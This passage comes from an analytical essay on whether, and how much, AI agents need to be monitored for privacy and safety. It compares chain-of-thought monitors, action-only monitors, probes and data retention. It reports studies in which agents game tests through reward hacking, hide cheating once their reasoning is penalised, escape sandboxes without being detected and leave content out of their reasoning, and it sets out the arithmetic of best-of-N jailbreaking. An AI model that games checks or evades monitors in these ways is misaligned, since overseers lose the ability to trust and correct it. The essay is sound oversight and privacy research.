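| Tool design | How much control does the user have over thresholds? | The developer may have fixed them |
| Data management | What are the retention and deletion policies? | The firm and the developer may have different ones |
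| Timelines and resources | How urgent and how grave is the potential harm? | A misdirected email leaves in seconds, so a weekly review would come too late |

The framework does not determine whether a measure is proportionate. It is meant as a set of prompts for finding a less intrusive method, and its last two factors are secondary to intrusion itself. Many interviewees, especially lawyers, distrusted numerical scores. One thought that each technique might get a number, but that the numbers would need adjusting for "cocktails of techniques" that reveal more together than separately. The eight searches are a good example of this combined effect.

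The framework usefully treats a monitor's errors as a privacy problem. The less certain an algorithm is, the more material people usually have to inspect, so a monitor that often can't tell a hijacked agent from a normal one will send more of Tom's mail to human reviewers. Improving it may require training on real correspondence, which intrudes on people now to reduce intrusion later. Janjeva and colleagues say that an organisation making this trade should measure whether the promised reduction happens. Their interviewees rarely or never mentioned the volume of data or how intrusion grows with the number of people affected, which is surprising given that some of these agencies collect data in bulk.

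### When only a machine reads

Neither approach settles whether monitoring is intrusive when a machine reads something and no person does. The purest case is a classifier that reads every message Nadia's agent opens, outputs "continue" or "stop", and stores nothing.

The argument that this is harmless is that nobody new knows about Tom's appointment after the classifier has run. A government lawyer interviewed by Janjeva and colleagues accepted that selection by machine invades privacy, but thought it important that, at first, it does so without "being apparent to human consciousness". In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) imagine a more capable version, an AI inspector with full access to a private computer. It would report whether it found criminal activity, then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public so that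 everyone could check how it worked.

An English court took a similar view of facial recognition. In *Bridges v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Mr Bridges complained that police cameras had scanned his face in public. Janjeva and colleagues explain that the Court of Appeal treated the processing of an unmatched face as passive, and found a material intrusion only if the system flags someone as a possible match and an officer then reviews it. On this point the court agreed with the police that the effect on Mr Bridges was negligible, and that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight, since "It is not a question of simple multiplication". By the same reasoning, the classifier would hardly intrude on Nadia unless it returned "stop" and somebody looked.

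The opposing view is that collecting, storing and processing the data are themselves intrusive, whether a person or a machine does them. Our classifier stores nothing, so anyone who objects to it on these grounds has to object to the processing, and explain why processing is bad if no one learns anything from it.

Monitoring can be intrusive even if no human reads the text. The classifier might harm Nadia by wrongly stopping her reply or suspending her account. It can also have a chilling effect, where people avoid doing lawful things because they think they are being monitored. For example, Nadia might not ask the agent about her own sick leave. This effect depends on what she believes about the classifier, so deleting the text reduces it only if she knows about the deletion and trusts it.

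Nadia would have trouble checking this. As Kochar and colleagues point out, users can inspect their own machines to see whether an agent kept anything, but they have to take the company's word about an agent in the cloud. The developer could later add storage or human review to the classifier, and the reviewers would already have access to everything. Only 6 of the 30 products that Kochar and colleagues audited let users opt out of human review. Publishing the source code, as with the imagined inspector, would help somewhat, but Nadia would also need evidence that the published program was the one running.

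Analysis may also be a violation in itself. Bostrom and Shulman, despite their inspector, suggest that an AI able to build an accurate model of somebody's inner thoughts from their public behaviour might violate privacy "merely by thinking". The classifier in our example does much less, but a monitor that inferred from scattered clues that Tom was seriously ill would come closer to violating his privacy, even if it then kept no record of it.

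On balance, the people who see little harm in the classifier have the better case about Tom's secret, but they would be wrong to conclude that there is no intrusion. A law enforcement lawyer whom Janjeva and colleagues interviewed read *Bridges* as holding that the intrusion is negligible but real, and the difference matters for a necessity test. If machine reading didn't count at all, a developer could run fifty classifiers over the same mailbox without justifying any of them. If it counts a little, the developer has to replace a classifier that reads Tom's mail with one that reads only the agent's actions, provided the second catches as much.

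The court's refusal to multiply a small intrusion by the number of people affected is less persuasive when a developer is choosing a monitor for millions of mailboxes. The court was deciding one man's complaint about what had happened to him, while the developer's decision covers every mailbox. Critics of the judgment argue that intrusions too small to matter individually can become disproportionate at that scale.

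### Information that leaves its context

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on how information flows, whereas the argument over machine reading assumes that it depends on who knows what. As Kochar and colleagues summarise the theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. Each flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, or the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence.

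When Tom tells Nadia about his hospital appointment, he is both sender and subject, and she is the recipient. The information is about his health, and the unstated terms are that she will use it to find another day. The appointment isn't a secret, since he volunteered it, but he would still have a complaint if the firm told an insurer, because the recipient and the terms would both have changed. The theory explains his complaint better than the idea that privacy means secrecy.

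The agent's use of the older thread about his brother's debts is a clearer breach. Tom presumably sent it to get advice, and the agent retrieved it while looking for a free Tuesday. No norm of accountancy requires that, whether or not any monitor is running. An automated check for hijacking attempts is easier to defend, since people have long accepted that mail services scan messages for viruses and spam. A developer's employee reading the thread, or an advertising system drawing on it, would be much harder to fit into any arrangement Tom would recognise.

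Nobody has settled the norms for AI agents yet. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent that reads a firm's mail is more like a secretary, whom clients expect to read it, or more like an outsider. Kochar and colleagues favour the theory but consider turning social contexts into technical rules a major challenge. Software can keep two chat sessions apart, but those boundaries may not match the ones people care about.

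Expectations also change in response to what companies do. Some of the people Janjeva and colleagues interviewed thought that as algorithms become part of daily life, the public may come to expect less privacy from them. People put up with cameras on a busy high street but would be upset to find them in a place of worship, and that could change too. If appropriateness depended only on current expectations, a company could monitor everyone until monitoring became normal, then cite the new norm in its defence. So the theory is more useful for noticing that a flow of information has changed than for deciding whether the change is acceptable.

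### People who never chose the agent

Nadia has some control over this. She can read the firm's policy, change a setting, or write to Tom herself when the subject is delicate, though she may not be free to refuse a tool her employer wants her to use. Tom has no such control because he doesn't know the agent exists. If he did, his main remedy would be to stop writing to his accountant. His brother has even less say, since he may never have written to the firm.

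The usual privacy tools don't protect people other than the user. Kochar and colleagues propose an unusually thorough set of controls, covering what an agent may collect, whether employees may review it, and whether the agent may stay active after a task, but they design all of these controls for the user. Under their scheme, Nadia decides whether a stranger at the developer may read the record of her errand. Her decision also applies to Tom and to everyone else whose messages are in her mailbox, even if there are 400 of them.

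Security agencies use the term collateral intrusion for intrusion on people who, like Tom, are of no interest to the investigation. Opinions differ on how much it should count. Some of the lawyers in the study by Janjeva and colleagues thought that targeting a particular person needs stronger justification, because agencies often throw away bystanders' data without analysing it. British law, however, singles out bulk personal datasets for special attention because most of the people in them are unlikely to be of interest. The second view seems more relevant to agents, because a monitor that looks for hijacking has no suspect when it starts, and nearly everybody whose mail it reads will be a bystander.

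Monitoring may also protect Tom's privacy. A hijacked agent could send his mail to a criminal, and the scanner that reads his messages may be what prevents it. He therefore has a privacy interest both in the scanner working and in its reading as little as possible. A firm that dropped the scanner to protect his privacy might leave him worse off.

Somebody needs to consider Tom's interests separately. A firm that asked only its staff whether they minded the monitor would leave him out, and so would a developer that looked only at its customers' settings. The label that Chan discusses would at least let him decide what to put in his next message, though it would come too late for the one he has already sent. Since his consent isn't available, most of his protection has to come from limits on what the firm and the developer may do without it. A necessity test is one such limit, and it matters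 more for Tom than for Nadia, who has other ways to protect herself.

### Whether the agent has a claim of its own

The agent is the one participant that the monitor watches at every step. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, credits Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) with showing that making AI systems safe is in tension with treating them well, if it is possible to treat them badly at all. Surveillance is part of this tension because safety researchers want to read a model's reasoning and inspect its internal workings, and doing the equivalent to a person would raise serious ethical questions.

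In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that creates Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is conscious and at least as intelligent as a normal adult. The company constantly monitors her behaviour and thoughts to make sure that her goals are safe, usually without her knowledge, because it wants to know how she thinks when she believes she is unobserved. Bradley and Saad conclude that this probably wrongs her, much as a futuristic totalitarian state would wrong its citizens by tracking their thoughts. The company could train her until she agreed to the monitoring, but her agreement would not make it acceptable if it depended on earlier deception and brainwashing.

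Bostrom and Shulman take the interests of digital minds seriously and support a lot of inspection, partly to protect those minds. Someone could create, imprison or torture a digital mind inside a private computer without anybody noticing, so they think society may need something like child protection services for such minds. They also say that misaligned AIs may need close surveillance while the technology is still dangerous. They suggest monitoring an AI's private thoughts, in case it creates conscious beings in its own mind and abuses them. On their view, an AI with moral claims might want inspectors, and AIs that society restricts for public safety may be owed compensation.

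Present AI systems may have no privacy interests. An agent can have a claim to privacy only if things can go better or worse for it, and the mainstream academic view is that today's language models are unlikely to qualify. In 2023, however, Bostrom and Shulman wrote that it was "not obvious" whether existing systems were conscious to some degree. MINT Lab cites estimates of at least 4.5% for the chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and 50% by 2050.

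Even if an agent is conscious, it may not find monitoring intrusive. People mind surveillance partly because they fear embarrassment and punishment, and because they want some part of life to themselves. Emma would presumably feel the same, since she has a humanlike mind. An agent that has only ever reasoned in text on a company's servers might not care who reads it. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to advanced successors of current models, but the comparison with a human citizen is much weaker for those systems.

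If agents had privacy interests, the necessity test would have to cover them too, and it would reject fewer monitors. Suppose a monitor could read either Tom's messages or the agent's reasoning and would catch the same number of hijackings either way. Reading the agent's reasoning is probably better for Tom, even if it sometimes mentions the hospital, so today the test would rule out reading his messages. If the agent's privacy also counted, each option would be worse for someone. The test would then rule out neither, and the firm would have to weigh Tom's privacy against the agent's.

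Suppose that both parties' privacy has equal general weight and, generously, that this particular agent has a 4.5% chance of having a privacy interest. Under Alexy's formula, a serious harm to the agent, scored 4, would count for 4 × 0.045 = 0.18, while a light but certain harm to Tom would count for 1. If the chance were 50%, the harm to the agent would count for 2 and outweigh the harm to Tom.

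Telling employees that they are being monitored makes the monitoring less intrusive, and telling an agent might do the same. But an agent that knew when it was being watched could behave well only at those times, so monitoring with notice might catch less. If so, the necessity test would allow the company to watch Emma in secret, because monitoring with notice would not work equally well. Any objection to the secrecy would then have to come at the balancing stage.

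An agent also might not share Tom's interest in having the developer delete everything quickly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of early AI systems so that a later society can compensate them. A system that could benefit from this might prefer the developer to keep as much as possible.

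## Is reading the agent's reasoning necessary?

An agent's chain of thought is useful to a monitor because it often shows what the agent is trying to do. But reading it is intrusive, since it tends to repeat personal data that never reaches the answer. There is good evidence that reading it helps to catch harm, so it passes the suitability test. Necessity is harder to establish, because a developer has to show that no less intrusive method would catch as much harm. Whether such a method exists depends on the kind of harm the developer is looking for.

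### What reasoning adds to actions

Suppose Nadia's agent forwards Tom's message to an address outside the firm. The tool call looks the same whether the agent confused two contacts, obeyed an instruction hidden in an email, or decided that an outside service would sort out the calendar faster. The chain of thought isn't guaranteed to show which of these happened, but it may, because a model that reasons in text uses the text as a workspace, and a plan with many steps is hard to carry out without writing some of it down.

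OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. The company gave an agent half-written programs and told it to make all the tests pass, while GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, monitored the agent. In its reasoning, the agent was often explicit about cheating. In some cases it wrote "Let's hack", and in one it planned to add a function that would make the software skip every test, then did so.

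OpenAI compared a monitor that saw only the agent's actions with one that also saw its reasoning. The monitor with access to the reasoning caught far more of the cheating and missed hardly any that the other caught. OpenAI expects the gap to grow as agents do more complicated work, since one planted bug is hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code.

OpenAI also tried using the monitor in training, by lowering the agent's reward whenever the monitor found cheating in the reasoning. The agent cheated less, but the monitor missed nearly all the cheating that remained, because the agent no longer wrote about it. In this experiment the monitor was given only the reasoning, so it could not detect the altered tests. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought during training. That advice also limits what developers can do about personal data in the reasoning.

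### Comparing monitors that see different things

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested the idea more widely, with 13 evaluations in 24 simulated environments. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict something about an agent's behaviour, and the evaluations measure it in three ways:

- In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the agent's situation, for example by slipping it a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected what the agent did.
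- A process evaluation uses problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. The monitor has to work out which route the agent took.
- In an outcome-property evaluation, the researchers can measure some property of the result independently, such as whether the agent cheated, and the monitor has to predict it.

The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores monitors with a measure called g-mean². It multiplies the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor catches) by the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases that it clears):

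g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose that 10 of 100 trajectories are harmful. A monitor that flags nothing is right 90% of the time but scores 0 × 1 = 0, because it catches none of the harmful trajectories. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it clears none of the harmless ones. A monitor that catches 8 of the 10 harmful trajectories and clears 81 of the 90 harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Tossing a coin for each trajectory would score about 0.25.

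In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The main exception was a test of sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, and the reasoning revealed very little. OpenAI also compared three versions of a monitor on one of its models, o4-mini: one saw only the reasoning, one saw only the actions and answer, and one saw everything. Giving a monitor more time to think helped more when it could see the reasoning.

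The company could also get more information by asking the agent questions afterwards, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The agent's reasoning about the question was more informative than its reply.

These results are enough to establish suitability. They are also evidence that monitoring actions alone is not an equal substitute, but this evidence is weaker than it first seems. Process evaluations concern which route a model took to an answer, and actions reveal little about that whether or not the model did anything wrong. A firm that only wants to stop misdirected mail doesn't need to know the route, so the average across all the evaluations probably overstates what it would gain by reading the reasoning. OpenAI also warns that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may notice they are being tested.

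A necessity assessment needs the same comparison for the particular harm at issue. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a research group that tests AI models, suggests using measurements of monitors to decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs. Other developers can now run some of these comparisons because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's datasets and the code for g-mean².

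### Five months of watching coding agents

In 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, including the reasoning, of the coding agents its own staff use. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which the company reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and it found others that might have escaped notice.

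This shows that a company can read reasoning at a very large scale without people having to read much of it. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most one moderate alert for every 20,000 trajectories.

Comparing the monitor's flags with employee reports doesn't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI would need to know the total number of harmful trajectories, including any that neither the monitor nor the staff noticed. Suppose that employees reported 20 incidents (the number is invented) and the monitor flagged all of them. Even if those 20 were a random sample of all harmful trajectories, a monitor that misses 14% of harmful trajectories would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 20. The sample would not be random, because people report what they can see, such as a deleted file or a strange message, and a monitor is likely to catch the same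 things. A carefully hidden flaw in the code could escape both. For the same reason, the absence of top-level alerts could mean either that no agent was scheming or that the monitor could not detect it.

A better check is to test the monitor on cases where someone already knows the answer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations of AI models. AISI tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate the share it missed, and still treated its counts as lower bounds. OpenAI's deliberate tests could serve the same purpose. The number of tests that raised no alert would be much better evidence about misses than the number that did.

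The five months of monitoring would not show that OpenAI had to read the reasoning, even if the miss rate were known. To show that, the company would have to run a second monitor over the same trajectories with the reasoning removed and count the problems it missed that the first monitor caught. The setting is also favourable for privacy, because the users are employees working on company code, whereas Nadia's agent works in a mailbox full of other people's personal information.

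### Personal data that stays in the reasoning

If Nadia's monitor already reads Tom's messages, also reading the agent's reasoning reveals little more about his hospital appointment. The loss of privacy is greater when the designers have tried to keep his messages out. For example, Anthropic's coding monitor does not receive tool results, but adding the agent's reasoning to its input would expose much of their content.

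Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, measured how often this sort of repetition happens. They gave AI models invented user profiles with 26 items each, such as age and health conditions, and asked whether the model should share a particular item for a task like booking a restaurant. The instructions told the models to use placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real details. Most of the eight reasoning models used placeholders in about 1% of cases or fewer, and the best did so in 5%. Real details appeared in 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts, depending on the model. Green and colleagues examined 100 of these leaks by hand and found that about three-quarters were simple recall, such as a model writing down someone's age before deciding whether to share it.

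Later work found the same problem with third parties' data. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, set up assistants for organisations such as a hospital and a tax office. Each assistant had records on three invented people and a rule that users could see only their own. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

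Many of these requests were attempts to extract someone else's record, so ordinary office work would probably produce lower rates. But one model, Olmo 3 7B Think, copied out protected records in up to 32% of replies to questions unrelated to personal data. Rates vary widely between models, and the larger version of Google's Gemma 4 exposed records in only 3% of replies. Both studies used models whose full reasoning can be inspected, and the closed models that most companies sell may behave differently.

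Reasoning can also contain facts about people that nobody supplied. If Tom mentions the hospital in one message and asks about life insurance in another, the agent may conclude that he is seriously ill. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested agents on 1,000 similar tasks, in which combining information from several tools leads to a sensitive conclusion. Turning on reasoning reduced the share of final answers that leaked such a conclusion from 89.4% to 81.4%. In some of the cases where the answer did not leak the conclusion, the reasoning still contained it.

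The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an uncontrolled reasoning process can breach data minimisation, both by processing too much data and by inferring new categories of data about people. An inference about someone's health may fall under the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, and if it is wrong, it may also breach the rule that personal data must be accurate. The authority uses "chain-of-thoughts" for the agent's whole sequence of steps, so its warnings also cover searches and other tool calls. The guidance addresses organisations that use agents and does not discuss monitors that read reasoning. Still, if the agent should never have inferred that Tom was ill, it is hard to see why a monitor should be free to read that inference.

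Longer reasoning creates a conflict between safety and privacy. OpenAI found that models that think for longer are easier to monitor. But when Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for six times as long, the share of reasoning texts containing private data rose by about 12 percentage points, while privacy in the answers improved by about 10 points. Longer reasoning may therefore make an agent less likely to send Tom's private data to others, while exposing more of it to a monitor that reads the reasoning.

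One compromise is to remove personal data from the reasoning before the monitor reads it. Green and colleagues let models reason, replaced the personal details with placeholders, and then had the models answer from the cleaned text. On average, the models' usefulness fell by about 8 points and the privacy of their answers rose by about 3. Giving the monitor a cleaned copy while the agent keeps the original could avoid most of the loss in usefulness. But a filter that looks for names and numbers will miss conclusions that reveal personal information without stating it. In 96% of cases in Otroshi Shahreza's tests, the larger Gemma 4 correctly told users whether another person was born before them, without giving a date of birth.

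Developers could instead train models to leave personal data out of their reasoning. In its experiment, OpenAI penalised mentions of cheating. Penalising a mention of Tom's hospital is different and might do no damage, but it would still put pressure on the chain of thought, and a model could learn from it to write down less of the information it is using. A developer that tried this would need to measure monitorability before and after, because the training might protect Tom's privacy but make the monitor useless.

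### Whether actions are enough

The simplest alternative to reading an agent's reasoning is to monitor only its actions. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI that draws on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) write that this provides a basic level of oversight where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but they consider it insufficient on its own. They describe reasoning as currently the most informative signal.

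How much a developer loses by ignoring the reasoning depends on its aim. At Nadia's firm it might look like this:

| What the monitor looks for | Where the evidence is | Is the reasoning needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A message to someone Nadia didn't name | Her request and the recipient in the tool call | No |
| Deleting files that have nothing to do with the task | Her request and the tool call | Usually not |
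| Obeying instructions hidden in an email | The email, and often the reasoning | Perhaps not, if a scanner reads the email |
| Faking work so that it looks complete | Often only the reasoning | Probably |
| Pursuing a goal of its own through harmless-looking steps | The reasoning, if anywhere | Yes, while it remains informative |

For the first aim, a monitor that reads the reasoning fails the necessity test, because comparing two names would work equally well. For the last two, an action-only monitor is less intrusive but would probably catch less, so the test doesn't require the developer to switch to it. The hijacking case is awkward because both options expose Tom's mail, the scanner by reading it directly and the monitor by reading what the agent wrote about it.

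A developer can't justify reading everything by listing every aim in the table. If Nadia's agent can only draft replies for her to send, it is unlikely to do much harm through a series of innocent-looking steps. Balancing may then rule out reading its reasoning, even though no milder measure would work as well. The case for reading the reasoning is much stronger when an agent writes code for a payments system overnight.

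An agent's actions alone can sometimes expose even elaborate misbehaviour. In one AISI hacking test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt set off an ordinary security alert. Experts disagree about whether action monitoring will be enough to prevent harm if developers combine it with safeguards that block, undo or re-run suspicious steps, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

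More recent results suggest that action-only monitoring is becoming less effective. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest tests, researchers had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try; with those included, about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape. The researchers tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

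The test shows that an action-only monitor can miss a lot, but not that reading the reasoning would have caught what it missed. A model that needs only a couple of steps to escape may not need to write out much reasoning.

A developer might also read the reasoning only after an action looks suspicious. The developer would then avoid reading most of Tom's correspondence, but the second check can't catch harm that the first one missed. If the first check catches 60 of 100 harmful tasks, reading the reasoning afterwards can remove false alarms but can't raise the total above 60. To catch 85, the developer would have to make the first check sensitive enough to flag at least 85 of the harmful tasks, and it would then flag a great many harmless ones too.

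### Reading and then discarding

A developer that needs to read the agent's reasoning may not need to keep it. A monitor that reads the text in temporary memory and then discards it is just as effective at stopping a harmful action as one that stores it, and it is less intrusive. Storing the reasoning for that purpose therefore clearly fails the necessity test.

AEPD recommends something close to this for components that serve several purposes, such as the language model at the centre of an agent. Under what it calls a "no log" policy, the component records where a request came from and what type it was, but not its content. The organisation can then record the content separately for each purpose, under its own rules. The guidance also asks organisations to keep records of the information that reasoning processes use, so they can trace errors and respect people's rights over their data. A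 firm could follow both recommendations by keeping the fuller record itself, but the text could then still exist after the developer deleted its copy.

Discarding everything also harms safety. OpenAI's follow-up questions work only while the agent still has its earlier reasoning in context, so a developer would have to ask them before deleting anything. A human reviewer can't check a flag if the text that triggered it has been deleted. The simplest solution is to keep flagged trajectories long enough to review them and delete the others immediately. At the rate of OpenAI's moderate alerts, that would mean keeping at most about one trajectory in 20,000.

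Keeping only flagged material would make it hard to find out what the monitor misses, because every missed case would be deleted. A developer can partly get around this by planting known cases or testing on trajectories from volunteers, though planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Some harm also shows only when several requests are compared, which is another reason to keep content.

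### A score instead of a text

An activation probe might allow a developer to monitor an agent without any system reading its reasoning as text. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that make up its internal state. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and produces a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each number a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

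score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Real models have thousands of activations at each step, but this example uses three. If h is (0.8, −0.2, 0.5), w is (2, 1, −1) and b is −0.5, the weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.9. Adding b gives 0.4, which σ turns into a score of about 0.6.

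Engineers find the weights by recording the activations for labelled examples, such as normal and hijacked runs, and adjusting the weights until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible. Running the probe takes very little extra compute. The model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only one multiplication for each number, while a conventional monitor has to run a second model over the whole trajectory.

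Probes also have a considerable privacy advantage. A score of 0.6 for hijacking contains nothing about hospitals or debts, and the developer can discard the activations along with the text. But this advantage depends on what the engineers train the probe to detect. A probe that scored whether Tom was ill would produce health data, even though its output was a single number. Training a probe on real mailboxes would also intrude on their owners, as would training any other monitor on them.

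Probes also have practical limits. Only someone with access to the model's internal state can run one, which usually means the developer. Nadia's firm, which reaches the model over the internet, would have to trust the developer to do it. When a probe's score is high, someone or something still has to read the text to find out why, so probes reduce the amount of reading without removing the need for it.

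Taylor and colleagues, citing 2026 work by Kramár and others, report that developers are starting to use linear probes for some production purposes. But Taylor and colleagues judge that methods based on a model's internal state are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, complains that the company had no such method to fall back on, although it was trying to develop some.

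A probe could replace a monitor that reads reasoning only if it matched the monitor's detection and false alarm rates on the same trajectories. Suppose both catch 85% of harmful tasks, but the reading monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent ones and the probe wrongly flags 5%. If every flag goes to a human reviewer, the probe sends ten times as many innocent trajectories to be read. The probe would be much less intrusive for most people but more intrusive for those it wrongly flagged, so the necessity test couldn't rank the two. A developer could have the reading monitor check the probe's flags before any person saw them. Fewer trajectories would then be read at all, but harmful tasks the probe failed to flag would go undetected.

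### If the reasoning stops being informative

Monitoring the chain of thought is suitable only as long as the chain of thought reflects what the agent is doing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere warned that it might stop doing so. They called the method promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

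OpenAI now expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at two indirect signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect.

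AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. In AISI's tests, according to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. Earlier models could only manage problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the researchers gave explicit instructions, the result doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

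The loss will probably vary by type of harm. An agent that can do 40 minutes of work without writing anything down could plan a simple fraud invisibly, but a scheme that takes days of planning would probably still leave traces in the text. For now, reading the reasoning is easier to defend for long, complicated tasks than for short errands like Nadia's. That could change if developers adopt designs in which models reason entirely in their internal state. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

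Developers can also damage the signal by accident. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally graded some models on their chains of thought during training, a practice it had advised against. It investigated and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research, an outside safety group, judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

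A developer therefore can't establish suitability once and for all. If a new model's reasoning reveals half as much as the old one's, the monitor still reads as much about Tom but catches less. The developer would need to repeat the comparison with an action-only monitor for each new model, and stop reading the reasoning if doing so no longer caught more.

A weaker signal from the reasoning could also lead to more intrusive monitoring. The developer may ask for full tool results or months of stored trajectories instead, and argue that nothing milder works. That argument should be judged partly by what else the developer could have done. In its 2025 study, OpenAI found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can often nearly match a larger one that thinks briefly, while being easier to monitor. This takes more computing and slightly reduces capability, a tradeoff the company calls a "monitorability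 tax". If that option is available, a developer that chooses the less readable model to save money has a weak claim that it needs to read more of Tom's mail.

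## Must content be kept to catch harm spread over many requests?

Some harm is visible only when requests are compared, and a monitor that discards each request after reading it can't compare today's with last week's. Cross-request detection looks for such harm by examining several requests, sessions or accounts together. This seems to require keeping content, which would conflict with zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them.

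In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models because it wanted to look for harm spread over many requests. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced systems that look for such harm while the content stays with the customer. Disputes about necessity are usually about whether a less intrusive method could exist, and in this case the companies built one.

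### What a check on one request misses

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security engineer might ask either question in the course of ordinary work, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

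Best-of-N jailbreaking is a cruder attack, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 variations and the attempts are independent. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system that could see all these near-identical requests could easily recognise the attack and block the account long before the 300th attempt.

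The use of stolen passwords and access keys is harder to spot. A thief who uses a firm's key may send requests that look normal one at a time, so the overseer has to know what is usual for that account. Similarly, if an agent carries on after its user has told it to stop, its actions look normal unless the monitor has access to that instruction. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one agent gave tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

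### Six sessions, nine days apart

Keeping content for a limited time doesn't guarantee that a detector will find a pattern. Suppose an accountancy firm's agent is supposed to check each invoice against the order before approving it, but skips the check in six sessions, each nine days after the last. One skipped check looks like an ordinary slip, so the detector reports a fault only when it has records of five. Five of these sessions span 36 days, so the detector will miss the pattern if content is kept for less time than that.

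The sessions fall on days 0, 9, 18, 27, 36 and 45. If the firm keeps content for 30 days, it deletes the first session before the fifth takes place. The most sessions a window of W days can hold at once is W divided by 9, rounded down, plus one, up to all six.

| Content kept for | Most sessions visible at once | Does the detector see five? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 | No |
| 30 days | 4 | No |
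| 36 days | 5 | Yes |
| 45 days | 6 | Yes |

The detector with a 30-day window would never report this fault, however long the agent kept making it, and a seven-day window would be no better than keeping nothing. The choice of window length therefore determines which patterns can be found.

The firm could also change the detector. It asks for five sessions because asking for fewer raises more false alarms. Say that the sign of a skipped check appears in 90% of faulty sessions and, by coincidence, in 5% of normal ones (the numbers are invented, and each session is independent). These are the results over six sessions:

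| Rule | Faulty agents caught | Normal agents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at the first sign | Nearly all | About 26% |
| Five signs in six sessions, 45-day window | About 89% | About 2 in a million |
| Four signs in a row, 30-day window | About 79% | About 18 in a million |

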